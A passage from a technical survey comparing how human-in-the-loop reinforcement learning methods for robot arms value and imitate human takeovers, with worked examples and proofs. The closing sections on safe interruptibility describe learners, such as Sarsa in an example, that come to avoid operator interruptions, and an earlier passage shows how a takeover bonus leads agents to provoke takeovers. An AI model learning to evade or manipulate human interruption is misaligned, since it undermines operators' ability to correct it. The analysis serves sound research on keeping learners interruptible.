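Without a margin loss, RLPD needs another way to avoid absurd values for untried actions, such as the value of 14 for "up" in s₆. It uses layer normalisation, which rescales the critic's internal features so that no Q-value can exceed the size of the final layer's weights. An untried action may still look attractive, but the agent can then try it and find out whether it is good. When Ball and colleagues cut the prior data for a set of simulated robot-hand tasks to 22 human demonstrations, RLPD beat the best earlier method with layer normalisation but made no progress on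 any of the tasks without it. RLPD also effectively solved six maze tasks for which the prior data contained only suboptimal trajectories. None of these data came from live takeovers, so the results are stronger evidence for learning from poor data in general than for learning from poor corrections.

HIL-SERL applies RLPD to real robot arms. One buffer starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other starts empty. During training, Luo and colleagues store each takeover in both buffers but the agent's own transitions only in the second. Each batch again draws half its transitions from each buffer.

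So the loss is uniform, but the sampling is not. If a share *h* of the online steps is human, the human share of a batch is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12 h$$

HIL-SERL draws half of each batch from the online buffer and half from the demonstration buffer, so if 10% of the online steps are human, 55% of the batch is human. It also draws each takeover step more often than each agent step, because takeover steps are in both buffers. Suppose the online buffer contains 10,000 transitions, 1,000 of them human, and the demonstration buffer contains those same 1,000 plus 3,000 from the original demonstrations. Each takeover step is then drawn 3.5 times as often as each agent step.

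The critic shares its parameters across states and actions, so it fits frequent samples more closely and makes larger errors elsewhere. If it could store every value separately, sampling would affect only the speed of learning. Luo and colleagues describe HIL-SERL as weighting human data by their relevance to the current policy, but the loss contains no such weight, so any such weighting has to come from the critic's values.

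For tasks that use the gripper, HIL-SERL trains a separate critic for the discrete commands "open", "close" and "stay". This critic's target uses the maximum value over next actions, as in Q-learning. HIL-SERL therefore uses both kinds of target, which can give very different values to a mistake that a human then corrects.

### One rescue, three targets

Suppose the agent drifts towards an obstacle and earns no reward. It would fail if left alone, but a human takes over for two steps. The first step earns nothing, and the second completes the task for a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

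The Monte Carlo target for the drift is the logged return, 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. This value is correct if a human will always rescue the agent in the same way.

Working backwards from the end, Q-learning gives the human's second action a value of 1, the human's first action 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the drift 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The 0.81 assumes that the agent will take the best action from the next step onwards, not that a human will rescue it. The human has shown that the best action at that step is worth at least 0.9, so the value is right for an agent that can eventually learn the recovery.

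The actor-critic target uses the agent's own next action. That action would fail, so its value is 0 and the target for the drift is 0.9 × 0 = 0, which is correct for the current agent acting alone. The target rises to 0.81 as the actor learns the recovery.

To see whether this matters, suppose the agent can instead go straight, after which one correct action earns the reward of 1. For now it gets that action right only half the time, and nobody rescues it when it fails.

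| Target | Value of drifting | Value of going straight | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, averaged over many episodes | 0.81 | 0.45 | drifting |
| Q-learning, after learning the recovery | 0.81 | 0.90 | going straight |
| Actor-critic, before learning the recovery | 0 | 0.45 | going straight |

With Monte Carlo targets, the agent would learn to drift because drifting brings a competent human to finish the task. With exact values, neither bootstrapped target causes this error. Q-learning still gives drifting a high value, but the agent learns to go straight because that is worth more.

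### Does the uniform update overvalue mistakes?

In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that giving every transition the same update leads the agent to repeat its mistakes. In their account, credit for a success after a rescue spreads back through the whole episode, including to the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. Their method, PACT, lowers the targets for the steps it identifies as mistakes.

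That account describes Monte Carlo targets well, but the target it gives for HIL-SERL is the actor-critic one, in which the agent chooses the next action. In the rescue example, this target gives the drift a value of 0 until the agent can recover on its own, so the uniform update does not by itself pass the human's success back to the agent's mistake.

Overvaluation can still arise through function approximation. In the state where the human took over, the critic's data show the human's action leading to success but contain no results for the agent's own action, because the human always overrode it. A neural network tends to give similar values to similar actions. If the agent's action differs from the human's by a few millimetres, the critic may assign it much of the human action's value, even if that difference would cause failure. Suppose it assigns 60% of that value, or 0.54. The target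 for the drift becomes 0.9 × 0.54 ≈ 0.49, more than the 0.45 for going straight. The agent now favours the drift, and as long as the operator keeps taking over in that state, no new data will correct the error.

The actor makes this worse because it is trained to pick actions with high values, including values that are overestimated. Taking the lower of two critics' values offsets some of the error. The same extrapolation may be why long takeovers that end in success inflate values in HIL-SERL.

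Liu and colleagues measured the critic's values on five real-robot tasks, in episodes that contained a takeover and ended in success. On the steps that PACT flagged as mistakes, HIL-SERL's average value was above the logged return on every task, by 0.019 to 0.114, while PACT's was below it on every task, by 0.042 to 0.152.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the logged return includes the rescue. It doesn't show what the agent would have earned alone, and it isn't an upper limit on what the best policy could earn. Liu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98, so if the logged return were 0.6, a value of 0.66 would be correct for a policy that finishes about five steps sooner than the human did. Some of HIL-SERL's excess could therefore reflect a faster recovery than the one in the log.

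This seems unlikely on Assembly, the hardest task. HIL-SERL's agent succeeded in only 10% of its final trials, yet its critic's values for the flagged mistakes were 0.060 higher than the return with human help. That is probably a large overestimate for an agent that usually fails alone. Liu and colleagues also found that HIL-SERL's target values on the harder tasks peaked early and then fell slowly. This would make sense if the critic first extrapolated from successful takeovers and the agent's own failures later corrected it, but the measurements don't rule out other explanations. PACT's negative numbers also don't prove that its values are accurate.

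Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, argue that HIL-SERL has the opposite problem of giving successful corrections too little credit, because its targets depend on what the current agent would do next. They train their critic on Monte Carlo returns instead, again without using the flag. A critic like theirs would give the drift a value of 0.81. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, point out that such returns also credit the agent's mistakes before a human recovery.

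ReF-HIL also includes evidence of values that are too low. Its critic normally learns partly from a separate estimate based on successful human experience. Without that estimate, the critic's values after about five minutes of training were reasonable near the end of a cable-routing task but far too low for earlier steps. Its average error was 0.648, compared with 0.136 when the estimate was included. The agent completed the test episode alone, so no rescue inflated the return used for comparison. However, the test covered a single selected episode, and the reduced method still differed from HIL-SERL in other ways.

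The two complaints are compatible because a critic can overvalue a mistake made just before a successful takeover and also undervalue good actions many steps before the goal.

### RLIF's reward rule

RLIF replaces the task reward with a −1 just before each takeover, so the agent can't receive any reward for a successful rescue. Luo and colleagues run the RLPD algorithm unchanged on these rewards, and describe RLIF as a way to relabel the dataset.

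In the motherboard episode, if the agent's policy would still make the same moves and no later takeover is expected, the value is −1 for row 3, −0.9 for row 2 and −0.81 for row 1. The human's recovery in rows 4 to 6 has a value of 0, however well the human performed it. The drift therefore gets a lower value than any behaviour that needs no takeover, and the penalty also lowers the value of the actions that led to it.

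A bonus for takeovers would have the opposite effect. Suppose each human step in the rescue example earned an extra 0.5. Q-learning would value the human's second action at 1.5, the first at 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85, and the drift at 0.9 × 1.85 ≈ 1.67. Going straight would still be worth at most 0.9, so the agent would learn to provoke takeovers. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) identifies this danger and keeps its own takeover bonus out of the critic that supplies the targets.

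RLIF assumes that people can recognise bad behaviour even if they can't do better themselves. Luo and colleagues build this into their simulated operators, which choose actions with one policy but judge the robot with a separate value function that can be much better than that policy. They also prove a bound on how far RLIF's policy can fall short of the best one.

However, RLIF does not reward finishing the task. An agent could avoid every penalty by doing nothing, like the stationary car in Li and colleagues' experiments, as long as nobody took over.

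Data from real people suggest that a robot that stood still would probably provoke takeovers and collect penalties. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded about 200,000 transitions while eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Takeovers tended to follow periods in which progress, as estimated by a separately trained value function, had stalled or reversed.

The same data raise a doubt about RLIF's choice to penalise the step just before a takeover. Relative to the best available action, the agent's action was about as good in states where people took over as in states where they didn't. People seem to respond to poor progress over several steps, so the action just before a takeover may be harmless. Bootstrapping carries some of the penalty back to the steps that caused the problem, but the last step always gets the full −1.

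### What has to hold instead of human skill

The uniform update can tolerate poor human skill because it depends on other conditions instead, most obviously a reward that describes what people want. If the reward in the motherboard task covers only insertion, an agent may learn to scrape past a neighbouring component because it is quicker. Even if every operator avoided the component, the critic would not learn to value that caution, because the reward doesn't reflect it. An agent trained to imitate the operators would have learned to avoid the component without a reward for doing so.

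The reward also has to be accurate. HIL-SERL trains a classifier to recognise success from camera images, typically using about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples. Luo and colleagues report that it is generally more than 95% accurate on test data, and they collect more examples when they find errors. Even a small error rate could matter over a long episode. If the classifier independently mistook each failed frame for a success 1% of the time, an episode with 100 failed frames would have a 63% chance of at least one false success. The critic would then reinforce the action that preceded the false success, whether a human or the agent chose it.

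The agent also has to try alternatives to the human's action. If the operator always takes over in the same state, the uniform update may favour the human's action there, as imitation would, because there is no data on other actions in that state. HIL-SERL's operators found that the policy improved faster when they made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

When every transition gets the same update, the actor learns only from the critic, so the critic has to be reliable. An imitation term would give the actor a reasonable target, the human's action, even when the critic is wrong. Zhao and colleagues argue that the critic is often too inaccurate to follow early in training, and that copying people works better in states where they act consistently.

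### Poor corrections, and good ones learned slowly

The actor is not directly trained to copy an operator's consistent bias. If the operator always tilts the memory card by 10 degrees, the critic learns how well tilted insertions work. Once the agent tries a straighter angle and gets more reward, it can drop the tilt completely, whereas an imitation loss with a fixed weight would preserve part of it. But if both angles succeed equally often and equally quickly, the agent gains no reward by changing.

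If the operator steers left on one occasion and right on another, the critic can give both actions a high value, and the loss doesn't require the actor to average them. Before the agent has tried going straight ahead, the critic may wrongly give that a high value too, because it lies between two good actions. A few collisions should correct this error, if the operator allows them. In the experiments by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the final policies often preferred different actions from the human's, perhaps because a task could be solved in more than one way, such as by grasping from the other side. The uniform update allows such differences, whereas an imitation term would keep pulling the policy back toward the human's actions.

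If corrections come late, the agent can learn both the emergency manoeuvre and the value of avoiding the emergency. How strongly it prefers the safe route depends on the reward. If braking just before an obstacle only adds two steps, then at a discount factor of 0.98 the dangerous route has 96% of the safe route's value. An error of a few per cent in the critic could then make the dangerous route look better. Late takeovers also provide no examples of the earlier, safer action, so the agent has to find it on its own.

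Unnecessary takeovers mainly reduce exploration. With a task reward, interrupting good behaviour doesn't lower the value of the agent's previous action, as long as the agent could have continued well. RLIF, by contrast, gives that action a reward of −1. Takeovers that go on too long also raise the share of human actions in each batch. In Liu and colleagues' trials, people controlled HIL-SERL's robot for an average of 47.1% of steps. With half of each batch drawn from the demonstration buffer, about 74% of the batch would be human actions.

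The actor-critic target handles a bad handover well. If the human hands back control in a state the agent can't cope with, the human's last action gets a low value only until the agent learns to cope, because the learner computes a new target each time it draws the stored transition. With Monte Carlo returns, the value would stay low until newer episodes outweighed the original failure.

This dependence on the agent's ability is also why good corrections take a long time to have an effect. In the rescue example, the human's first action was excellent, but its actor-critic target is 0.9 times the value of the agent's own next action. If the agent can't yet perform the second human step, that value is 0. The agent therefore has to learn the second step before the first gets any credit, whereas behaviour cloning would start learning both at once.

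The delay grows with longer tasks. Suppose a perfect correction leaves the agent ten steps from the goal, the agent gets each step right with probability 0.8, and any error causes failure. It will succeed 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time, so even an exact critic would assign the correction only about a ninth of the value it would have if the agent finished perfectly. Wang and Wang's complaint about diluted credit applies here, because the estimate is accurate for the current agent but gives the actor only a weak training signal to copy a perfect action.

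In a simulated peg-insertion task, HIL-SERL needed 100,000 training steps to reach 100% success, while Wang and Wang's method reached 99% after about 4,400. Corrections can therefore take effect much faster than they do in HIL-SERL. Besides using a Monte Carlo critic, Wang and Wang's method outputs several actions at once and selectively imitates human actions. They have not yet reported tests that isolate the critic's effect, so the comparison doesn't show how much of HIL-SERL's delay comes from bootstrapping.

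## Deciding case by case whether to imitate

A fixed imitation weight preserves some of the operator's mistakes, and a uniform update is slow to use good corrections. Copying only the good corrections could avoid both problems, but corrections aren't labeled as good or bad, so the learner has to infer their quality. Some methods compare the critic's values for the human's action and the agent's own. Others check whether people act alike in similar states, or use the time when the takeover began.

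### Imitating only what the critic prefers

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and stack objects with the help of 100 recorded human demonstrations. They argue that a constant imitation loss always ties the actor back to the demonstrations. Their remedy, the Q-filter, keeps the loss only where the critic rates the human's action above the actor's:

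$$L_{BC}=\sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i)-a_i\rVert^2\;\mathbb{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i)>Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The actor is still trained to maximize the critic's value in every state. A test like this was necessary because the demonstrations were far from perfect. In the sliding task, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded.

If the operator always tilts the memory card by 10 degrees, a robot trained with the Q-filter and an accurate critic copies the operator only while its own tilt is more than 10 degrees. Below that, the imitation term vanishes and the robot learns from the reward to reduce the tilt to zero.

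*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) uses a more lenient filter, which stops the imitation only when the critic rates the actor's action clearly higher. The condition for copying becomes

$$Q(s,a_H)>Q(s,\pi(s))-\epsilon\,\lvert Q(s,\pi(s))\rvert$$

This tolerance makes the learner less likely to drop a good correction because of a small error in the critic, but it can also bring back the permanent compromise. Suppose a straight insertion is worth 1, the operator's tilted one is worth 0.92, and ε is 0.1. The tilted insertion passes the test even against a straight one, because 0.92 is above the threshold of 0.9. The imitation term therefore never switches off, and the robot keeps part of the tilt. The tolerance also shrinks to almost nothing where the critic's values are close to zero, as they often are early in training on a task that rewards only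 success.

### A critic that judges its own training data

The Q-filter is only as reliable as the critic. Early in training, the critic's value estimates for human actions are based on a small number of human transitions, and the filter uses those estimates to evaluate the same transitions.

The filter can block a good correction, as the two-step rescue from the previous section shows. With an actor-critic target, the human's first step has a value of 0 until the agent has learned the second. The agent's own bad action in that state also has a value of 0, so the human's action fails the test. The steps of a longer correction would pass the filter one at a time, starting from the last, so the agent would lose much of the speed that imitation is supposed to provide.

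The agent can also overestimate the value of an action it hasn't tried. DQfD's margin loss would push down the inflated value of 14 for "up" in s₆. If the agent chose "up", a Q-filter would instead switch off imitation in the state where the agent most needs it. The error would last as long as the operator kept taking over in that state.

The opposite error occurs when the critic is trained on many long takeovers that ended in success and overestimates the value of the human's actions. The filter then allows imitation nearly everywhere, and the method behaves like one with a constant imitation weight.

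Random errors matter too, especially when the values are close. If the human's action is worth 0.8 and the agent's 0.3, and the critic's errors in the two values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the critic would rank the actions wrongly about 24% of the time. Once the standard deviation had fallen to 0.1, it would almost never do so. If the true gap were only 0.05, the critic would still be wrong 36% of the time at that lower standard deviation, but each mistake would lose only 0.05 in value.

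Two other papers report problems with the Q-filter. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), where a network cloned from demonstrations supplied the actions to imitate, the filter gave worse results than smoothly reducing the imitation weight during training. The paper gives the filter's abrupt switching and the critic's early misjudgements as possible reasons, but doesn't separate their effects. *SCAPE* (2021) notes that the filter tends to produce oscillating gradients that keep the policy from converging. This makes sense when the two values being compared are nearly equal, because a small change in the critic can then turn the whole imitation term on or off between updates. *SCAPE* uses the filter anyway, because lowering the weight over time still lets the agent copy bad demonstrations in the meantime.

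### Choosing a winner with Monte Carlo values

Wang and Wang also rely on the critic, but they change both what it learns and what the actor does with it. Their rule, Max-Q selective imitation, compares the policy's action with one from the log and moves the policy towards the winner:

$$a^{\star}=\arg\max_{a\in\{\pi(s),\,a_b\}}Q(s,a),\qquad L_\pi=\lVert\pi(s)-a^{\star}\rVert^2$$

The critic trains on logged returns, so in the rescue example the human's first step is worth 0.9 as soon as the episode ends. The agent can then copy both steps at once, without the delay that an actor-critic target causes in a Q-filter.

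The actor is also never trained by gradient ascent on the critic's values, so it isn't pushed toward untried actions whose values are greatly overestimated. But if the policy already chooses such an action, that action wins the comparison and the actor doesn't imitate the human's correction. The target is then the policy's own output, so the loss has no gradient for a deterministic policy. The policy can therefore improve on the logged actions only through exploration, when a random variation works well, enters the log, and later wins a comparison.

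Wang and Wang choose one of the two candidates instead of blending them, because a blend would keep pulling a good policy back towards old actions. However, ranking errors do more harm when only one candidate is used, and they concede that noise early in training can lead to poor targets being selected. They reduce this noise by averaging several critics. If five critics had fully independent errors, averaging them would cut the 24% error rate above to about 6%. Critics that learn from the same few takeovers share many of their errors, so the real gain is probably smaller.

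Monte Carlo values create a different problem, because in the rescue example they rank the drift above going straight. If the policy currently goes straight and the batch contains an old drift, the rule moves the policy towards the drift and so imitates the agent's own mistake. The Q-filter avoids this because its imitation term covers only demonstrated actions.

### Consistency as a sign of skill

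Zhao and colleagues base the decision on the human's own behaviour instead. Their method, SiLRI, assumes that people's actions are worth copying in states where they act consistently, and that the critic is the better guide where they vary. It fits a normal distribution to the human actions in each state, with mean β(s) and average standard deviation σ(s). A network learns this from 20 demonstrations and from the takeovers, and can interpolate to states where nobody took over. The policy should then satisfy

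$$\lVert\pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2\le\kappa\,\sigma(s)+c$$

with κ = 6 and c = 0.1. To enforce this, the actor minimises

$$\frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\lVert\pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here λ(s) is an imitation weight that another network sets for each state. It grows in states where the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks towards zero where the policy stays within it. Dividing by λ(s) + 1 keeps a large weight from destabilising training.

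The rule can't distinguish a consistently good operator from a consistently bad one. In an example with a bad operator, the best action on one axis is 0, and the value falls with the square of the error. Actions range from −1 to 1, and the policy matches the human on the other axes. The results below assume an accurate critic and enough time for the weights to settle.

| Human's average action (best is 0) | Human's standard deviation σ | Limit on squared distance | Policy's final action |
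|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0 |

The limit is looser than it seems. With σ at 0.02, the policy may move 0.47 away from the human's average, which is more than 23 standard deviations. Even if the operator never varied, it could move 0.32. Reward can therefore remove a moderate bias completely, but a large one leaves a permanent error. The last two rows show that, of two operators with the same average error, the more erratic one does less lasting harm.

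In practice the weight doesn't always reach zero. Zhao and colleagues show that its average settled at about 0.3 on one task. If the weight were 0.3 in the state above, the policy would keep 23% of the human's error, regardless of what the limit allowed.

Operators' actions can vary even when all of them are good. If operators go round an obstacle on either side, their actions have a large σ, so SiLRI relaxes the limit and relies on the critic. This discards the information that both routes work, which mainly slows training. The mean of a single normal distribution also lies between the routes, where the obstacle is, so the imitation term pulls the policy towards a collision early in training, while λ is still large.

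The evidence for the premise is thin. Zhao and colleagues found that operators varied more in states that required precision, but that variation could come from many small adjustments, each right for a slightly different position. How consistent a person appears, as measured by σ, also depends partly on how long the network trains on the same data. Zhao and colleagues update the network only when 50 new human samples arrive, because its estimate of the variation can otherwise collapse to an extremely low value. SiLRI clones the commands for opening and closing the gripper without applying the test.

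### Reweighting the steps around a takeover

*Robot Learning on the Job* uses the start of each takeover to sort the data, in a method called Sirius. It has no critic. Every step belongs to one of four classes, and the imitation loss multiplies each step by the share its class should have, divided by the share it actually has. Takeover steps should make up half of the total, demonstrations keep their real share, and the 15 steps before each takeover get nothing. The agent's other steps make up the rest. A log of 1,000 steps might look like this:

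| Class | Steps | Actual share | Target share | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 200 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeover | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Just before a takeover | 150 | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| Other agent steps | 550 | 55% | 30% | 0.55 |

One takeover step counts about nine times as much as an ordinary agent step. Sirius selects which of the agent's actions to imitate, but it always imitates the human's. The weight of each takeover step rises as takeovers become rarer. If takeovers made up 1% of the log, each step, even a clumsy one, would have a weight of 50.

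The 15 steps cover about two seconds, the estimated average reaction time of the study's only operator. In the motherboard episode, this window would also discard row 1, where the agent did nothing wrong. With a slower operator, the window would miss the start of the mistake, and Sirius would train the agent to repeat it.

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this timing varies. Two operators watched 100 videos of failing robots five times each and marked when they would step in. Both were often inconsistent across viewings of the same video, and the timing of more than half of the takeovers differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by over 3.3 seconds, which is longer than Sirius's whole window. Operators may be more attentive when they hold the controls of a real robot that is about to break something, but a fixed window still seems unreliable.

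### Correcting the values before a takeover

PACT, a method by Liu and colleagues, looks for the robot's mistake instead of assuming that people take a fixed time to react. A small network learns from demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, with step *t* of a *T*-step demonstration labelled *t/T*. If the estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps before a takeover, PACT marks the start of a faulty stretch. The stretch ends when the estimate rises three times in a row, or just before the takeover if it doesn't. PACT should therefore ignore many unnecessary takeovers, because the estimate won't have dropped before them. But a robot that backs off to realign a part may seem to be losing progress, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that repetitive movements can make the network's estimates wrong.

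PACT then compares two values at the first step of the takeover, one for the policy's own action a_π there and one for the human's:

$$A=\max\big(Q(s_h,a_\pi)-Q(s_h,a_H),\,0\big)$$

and subtracts a share of the difference from the targets of the faulty steps:

$$y_t^{\text{new}}=y_t-e^{-3(t_r-t)/(t_r-t_a)}\,A$$

where t_a and t_r are the first and last faulty steps. If the critic rates the policy's action at 0.7 and the human's at 0.5, A is 0.2. For a faulty stretch of three steps, the targets drop by 0.01, 0.04 and 0.2, so most of the blame goes to the last step.

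PACT treats the human's action as correct and any disagreement as the critic's error. If the critic already rates the human's action higher, A is zero and nothing changes, which can leave the agent's mistake overvalued. In the previous section's extrapolation example, the agent's failing action got 0.54 and the human's got 0.9, so A would be max(0.54 − 0.9, 0) = 0. If the human's correction is poor and the critic correctly rates it below the agent's action, the penalty on the agent's earlier steps increases with the size of the human's error.

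For the actor, PACT adds a loss that draws the policy towards the human's action and drives it away from the overridden one:

$$L_{\text{pref}}=\lVert\pi(s)-a_H\rVert^2+\frac{1}{\lVert\pi(s)-a_\pi\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

The critic plays no part here, so a consistent bias at the start of takeovers keeps affecting the policy. The second part has a side effect when the human makes only a small adjustment. Suppose the overridden action is 0 and the human's is 0.1, on an axis from −1 to 1. With a tiny ε, this loss alone is lowest at 1, far beyond the human's action. The rest of the actor's loss has to keep the policy from overshooting.

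### Gating the human's influence by state

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, use a similar preference but avoid the overshoot. Their loss is the policy's distance from the human's action minus its distance from the overridden one:

$$L=g(s)\big(\lVert\pi(s)-a_H\rVert-\lVert\pi(s)-a_A\rVert\big)$$

In the example with 0 and 0.1, this stops pushing once the policy reaches 0.1. The gate g(s) sets how strongly the loss applies in each state. For takeover states, its training target is

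$$\sigma\big(Q(s,a_H)-Q(s,\pi(s))\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The takeover determines which actions the method compares, but the critic determines how strongly it imitates. The gate is therefore a soft Q-filter and has the same circularity. Because the gate uses the current policy's action rather than the one the human overrode, it can fall as the policy improves.

The gate can't fall far, though. Mo and colleagues give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so apart from a bonus for varied actions, the two values differ by at most 1 and the target stays between 0.27 and 0.73. Even if the critic correctly assigned 0 to the human's action and 1 to the policy's, imitation would keep more than a quarter of its full weight. Multiplying the difference by 10 before applying σ would let the target range from almost 0 to almost 1, but would also make it more sensitive to errors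 in the critic.

A second loss lowers the gate further by pushing it towards zero in states where the agent acted alone. If a state appears equally often with and without a takeover, the gate settles at half its target. An operator who stops intervening in certain states therefore reduces imitation there, even if the critic still gives the human's action a higher value than the agent's.

### Learning from unreliable timing without imitation

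GAINS has no imitation term. Like RLIF, it gives a reward of −1 on the step before a takeover, but it keeps a task reward of 10 for success. Zhang and colleagues argue that because people step in at different moments, the same action can lead to quite different returns, which a single average hides. The critic networks in GAINS instead predict a set of quantiles, which describe the whole range of likely returns. The method discards the highest quantiles from each target to limit overestimation.

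When the robot acts, the policy proposes several actions, and GAINS executes the one with the highest average over its lowest return quantiles. For example, one action might always return 8.4, while another returns 9 if the operator stays out and 8 in the 30% of cases where the operator takes over. The second action has the higher overall average, 8.7. But if GAINS considers only the worst 30% of outcomes, it picks the first, because 8.4 is higher than 8.

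So when the operator objects to an action only some of the time, the robot avoids the risk. This is sensible if the objections are warranted, but a nervous operator who sometimes interrupts a good action would also make the robot avoid it and collect less evidence about it. The robot is cautious only while gathering data, since the actor trains on average values. GAINS also does not estimate the operator's delay. If someone always reacts two seconds late, the −1 is always assigned to the wrong step, and modeling the returns in more detail won't correct that.

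### A fence around human actions

In ReF-HIL, Luo and colleagues combine elements of several of these rules. They first make the critic's values for human actions depend less on what the agent can currently do. To do this, they train a separate value estimate on demonstrations, takeovers that the human continued to success, and episodes that a person marked as beyond recovery. The estimate backs up values through states in the data, without using the current policy's next action. It sets a floor for the online critic. If the critic's value for a reference action, which is learned from successful human behaviour, falls below the floor, a loss pushes the value up. Values above the floor incur no penalty.

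In the two-step rescue, the floor could give the first human step a value near 0.9 before the agent had learned the second. The floor can also be too high. If a risky human action works half the time and the data include only the successes, the floor values the action as if it always worked. Marked failures counteract this, but ordinary timeouts aren't marked as failures.

The timing of a takeover matters because, for up to ten steps before it, the critic must rank the action taken below the reference action by a small margin. Unlike PACT's correction, this constraint directly compares the two actions in the same state, so it can still apply when the critic agrees with the human about the takeover itself.

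Then comes the part that replaces the imitation term. A network learns a score H(s, a) that is high near actions people have taken, and the policy may move freely wherever

$$H(s,a)\ge 0.9\,H(s,a_{\text{ref}})$$

Only the critic's values guide the policy inside this fence. Outside it, the method replaces them with values that decrease with distance from the reference action, so no outside action can look better. An inflated value like the 14 for "up" would have no effect there.

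Like SiLRI's limit, the fence widens where human actions vary more. Around a single repeated action, it extends 0.46 times the width of the bell curve that the method places on each human action. If the human's actions vary with a standard deviation twice that width, the fence extends about 1.03 times the width. It can in principle accept two separate routes around an obstacle, which SiLRI's single average cannot represent, but only if the human takes both nearly equally often. If 60% of the human actions go left and 40% go right, with similar spread, the right-hand route scores only two-thirds as high as the left, so it falls outside the fence when the reference is on the left.

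The fence handles a consistently biased operator less well than the Q-filter does. Suppose the operator always tilts the card by 10 degrees and the bell curve is 8 degrees wide. The policy can reduce the tilt to about 6.3 degrees but no further. Trying a straight insertion would not help, because ReF-HIL generally excludes transitions outside the fence from the critic's ordinary updates. The limit would change only if the operator inserted the card differently.

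## What has been proved about imperfect humans

Most proofs about poor corrections concern methods without an imitation term. Q-learning can reach the best policy however badly the human acts, and RLIF has a bound for humans who judge well but act badly. Both results hold only under conditions that a real operator may not meet.

### Convergence whoever acts

Tabular Q-learning keeps a separate value for every pair of state and action. After each step, it updates only the pair that the arm executed:

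$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\frac{1}{N(s,a)}\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

where N(s, a) counts how often that pair has occurred. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that these values converge to those of the best policy even if something keeps replacing the agent's actions. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1, and that every action occurs infinitely often in every state. They assume nothing about the skill of whoever replaces the actions.

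To see why, suppose that no value in the table is wrong by more than 10, and γ is 0.9. The target multiplies the next state's value by γ, so on average it is wrong by at most 9. Enough updates bring every value to within about 9 of the truth, then 8.1, and so on, whoever chose the actions.

The same paper proves convergence for a target that samples the next action from the agent's own policy, if the policy gradually settles on the highest-valued actions. This target is the tabular version of the actor-critic target in RLPD. Neither theorem covers HIL-SERL, because it uses neural networks instead of a table.

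An operator who always takes over in a certain state also breaks the condition that every action keeps occurring. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) solves this by having the agent ignore some interruptions. On the n-th visit to a state, the agent might obey an interruption with probability 1 − 1/√n and, when it isn't interrupted, explore at random with probability 1/√n. Each action then has a chance of at least 1/(mn) on that visit, where m is the number of actions. Over infinitely many visits, these chances add up to infinity, which is enough for the proof.

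They add up very slowly, though. With four actions and an operator who always intervenes, the agent would try only about 3.6 times in a million visits a particular action that neither it nor the operator prefers. On the hundredth visit, it would also have a one-in-ten chance of ignoring an interruption, which an operator trying to keep a robot from breaking a component wouldn't accept.

### Safe interruptibility

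Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that people can interrupt repeatedly without teaching them to resist or seek interruption. They call a learner safely interruptible if, in the limit, it acts as well as the best policy would if nobody were ever going to interrupt again. This has to hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any behaviour during the interruption, including bad behaviour. They assume the reward is correct.

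Q-learning meets this definition under their conditions. Standard Sarsa, a related algorithm, doesn't. Its target uses the next action that was actually executed:

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{executed}})$$

Sarsa updates the value of an action using the next action taken, so if a human chose that next action, the human's behaviour affects the value. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with a discount factor γ of 0.5. One option gives a reward of 0.9 at every step and never leads to an interruption, so its value is 1.8. The other gives a reward of 1 at every step and would have a value of 2 without interruptions, but it leads to a state where, at least half the time, an operator forces an action that earns no reward. This reduces its value to at most 1.75. Sarsa learns to prefer the first option and so avoids the operator, while Q-learning learns to prefer the second. Sarsa becomes safely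 interruptible if its target samples the next action from the agent's own policy.

By the same reasoning, takeovers also affect Monte Carlo returns and DQfD's 10-step target. Both credit a mistake with the rescue that followed, and they make a good action look worse if an interruption that lowered the return came after it.

The log must also pair each outcome with the executed action. In row 4 of the motherboard episode, the human overrode the agent and moved the arm up. If the system recorded the agent's proposed action next to the state that "up" produced, Q-learning would learn what happens when the agent proposes a bad action and a human corrects it. Langlois and Everitt point out that this makes the modification of actions part of the environment, so even Q-learning adapts to it.

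### When copying the interruption is a mistake

An imitation term removes this indifference by design. It trains the policy to copy the interruption, which is what the operator wants if the interruption is a correction.

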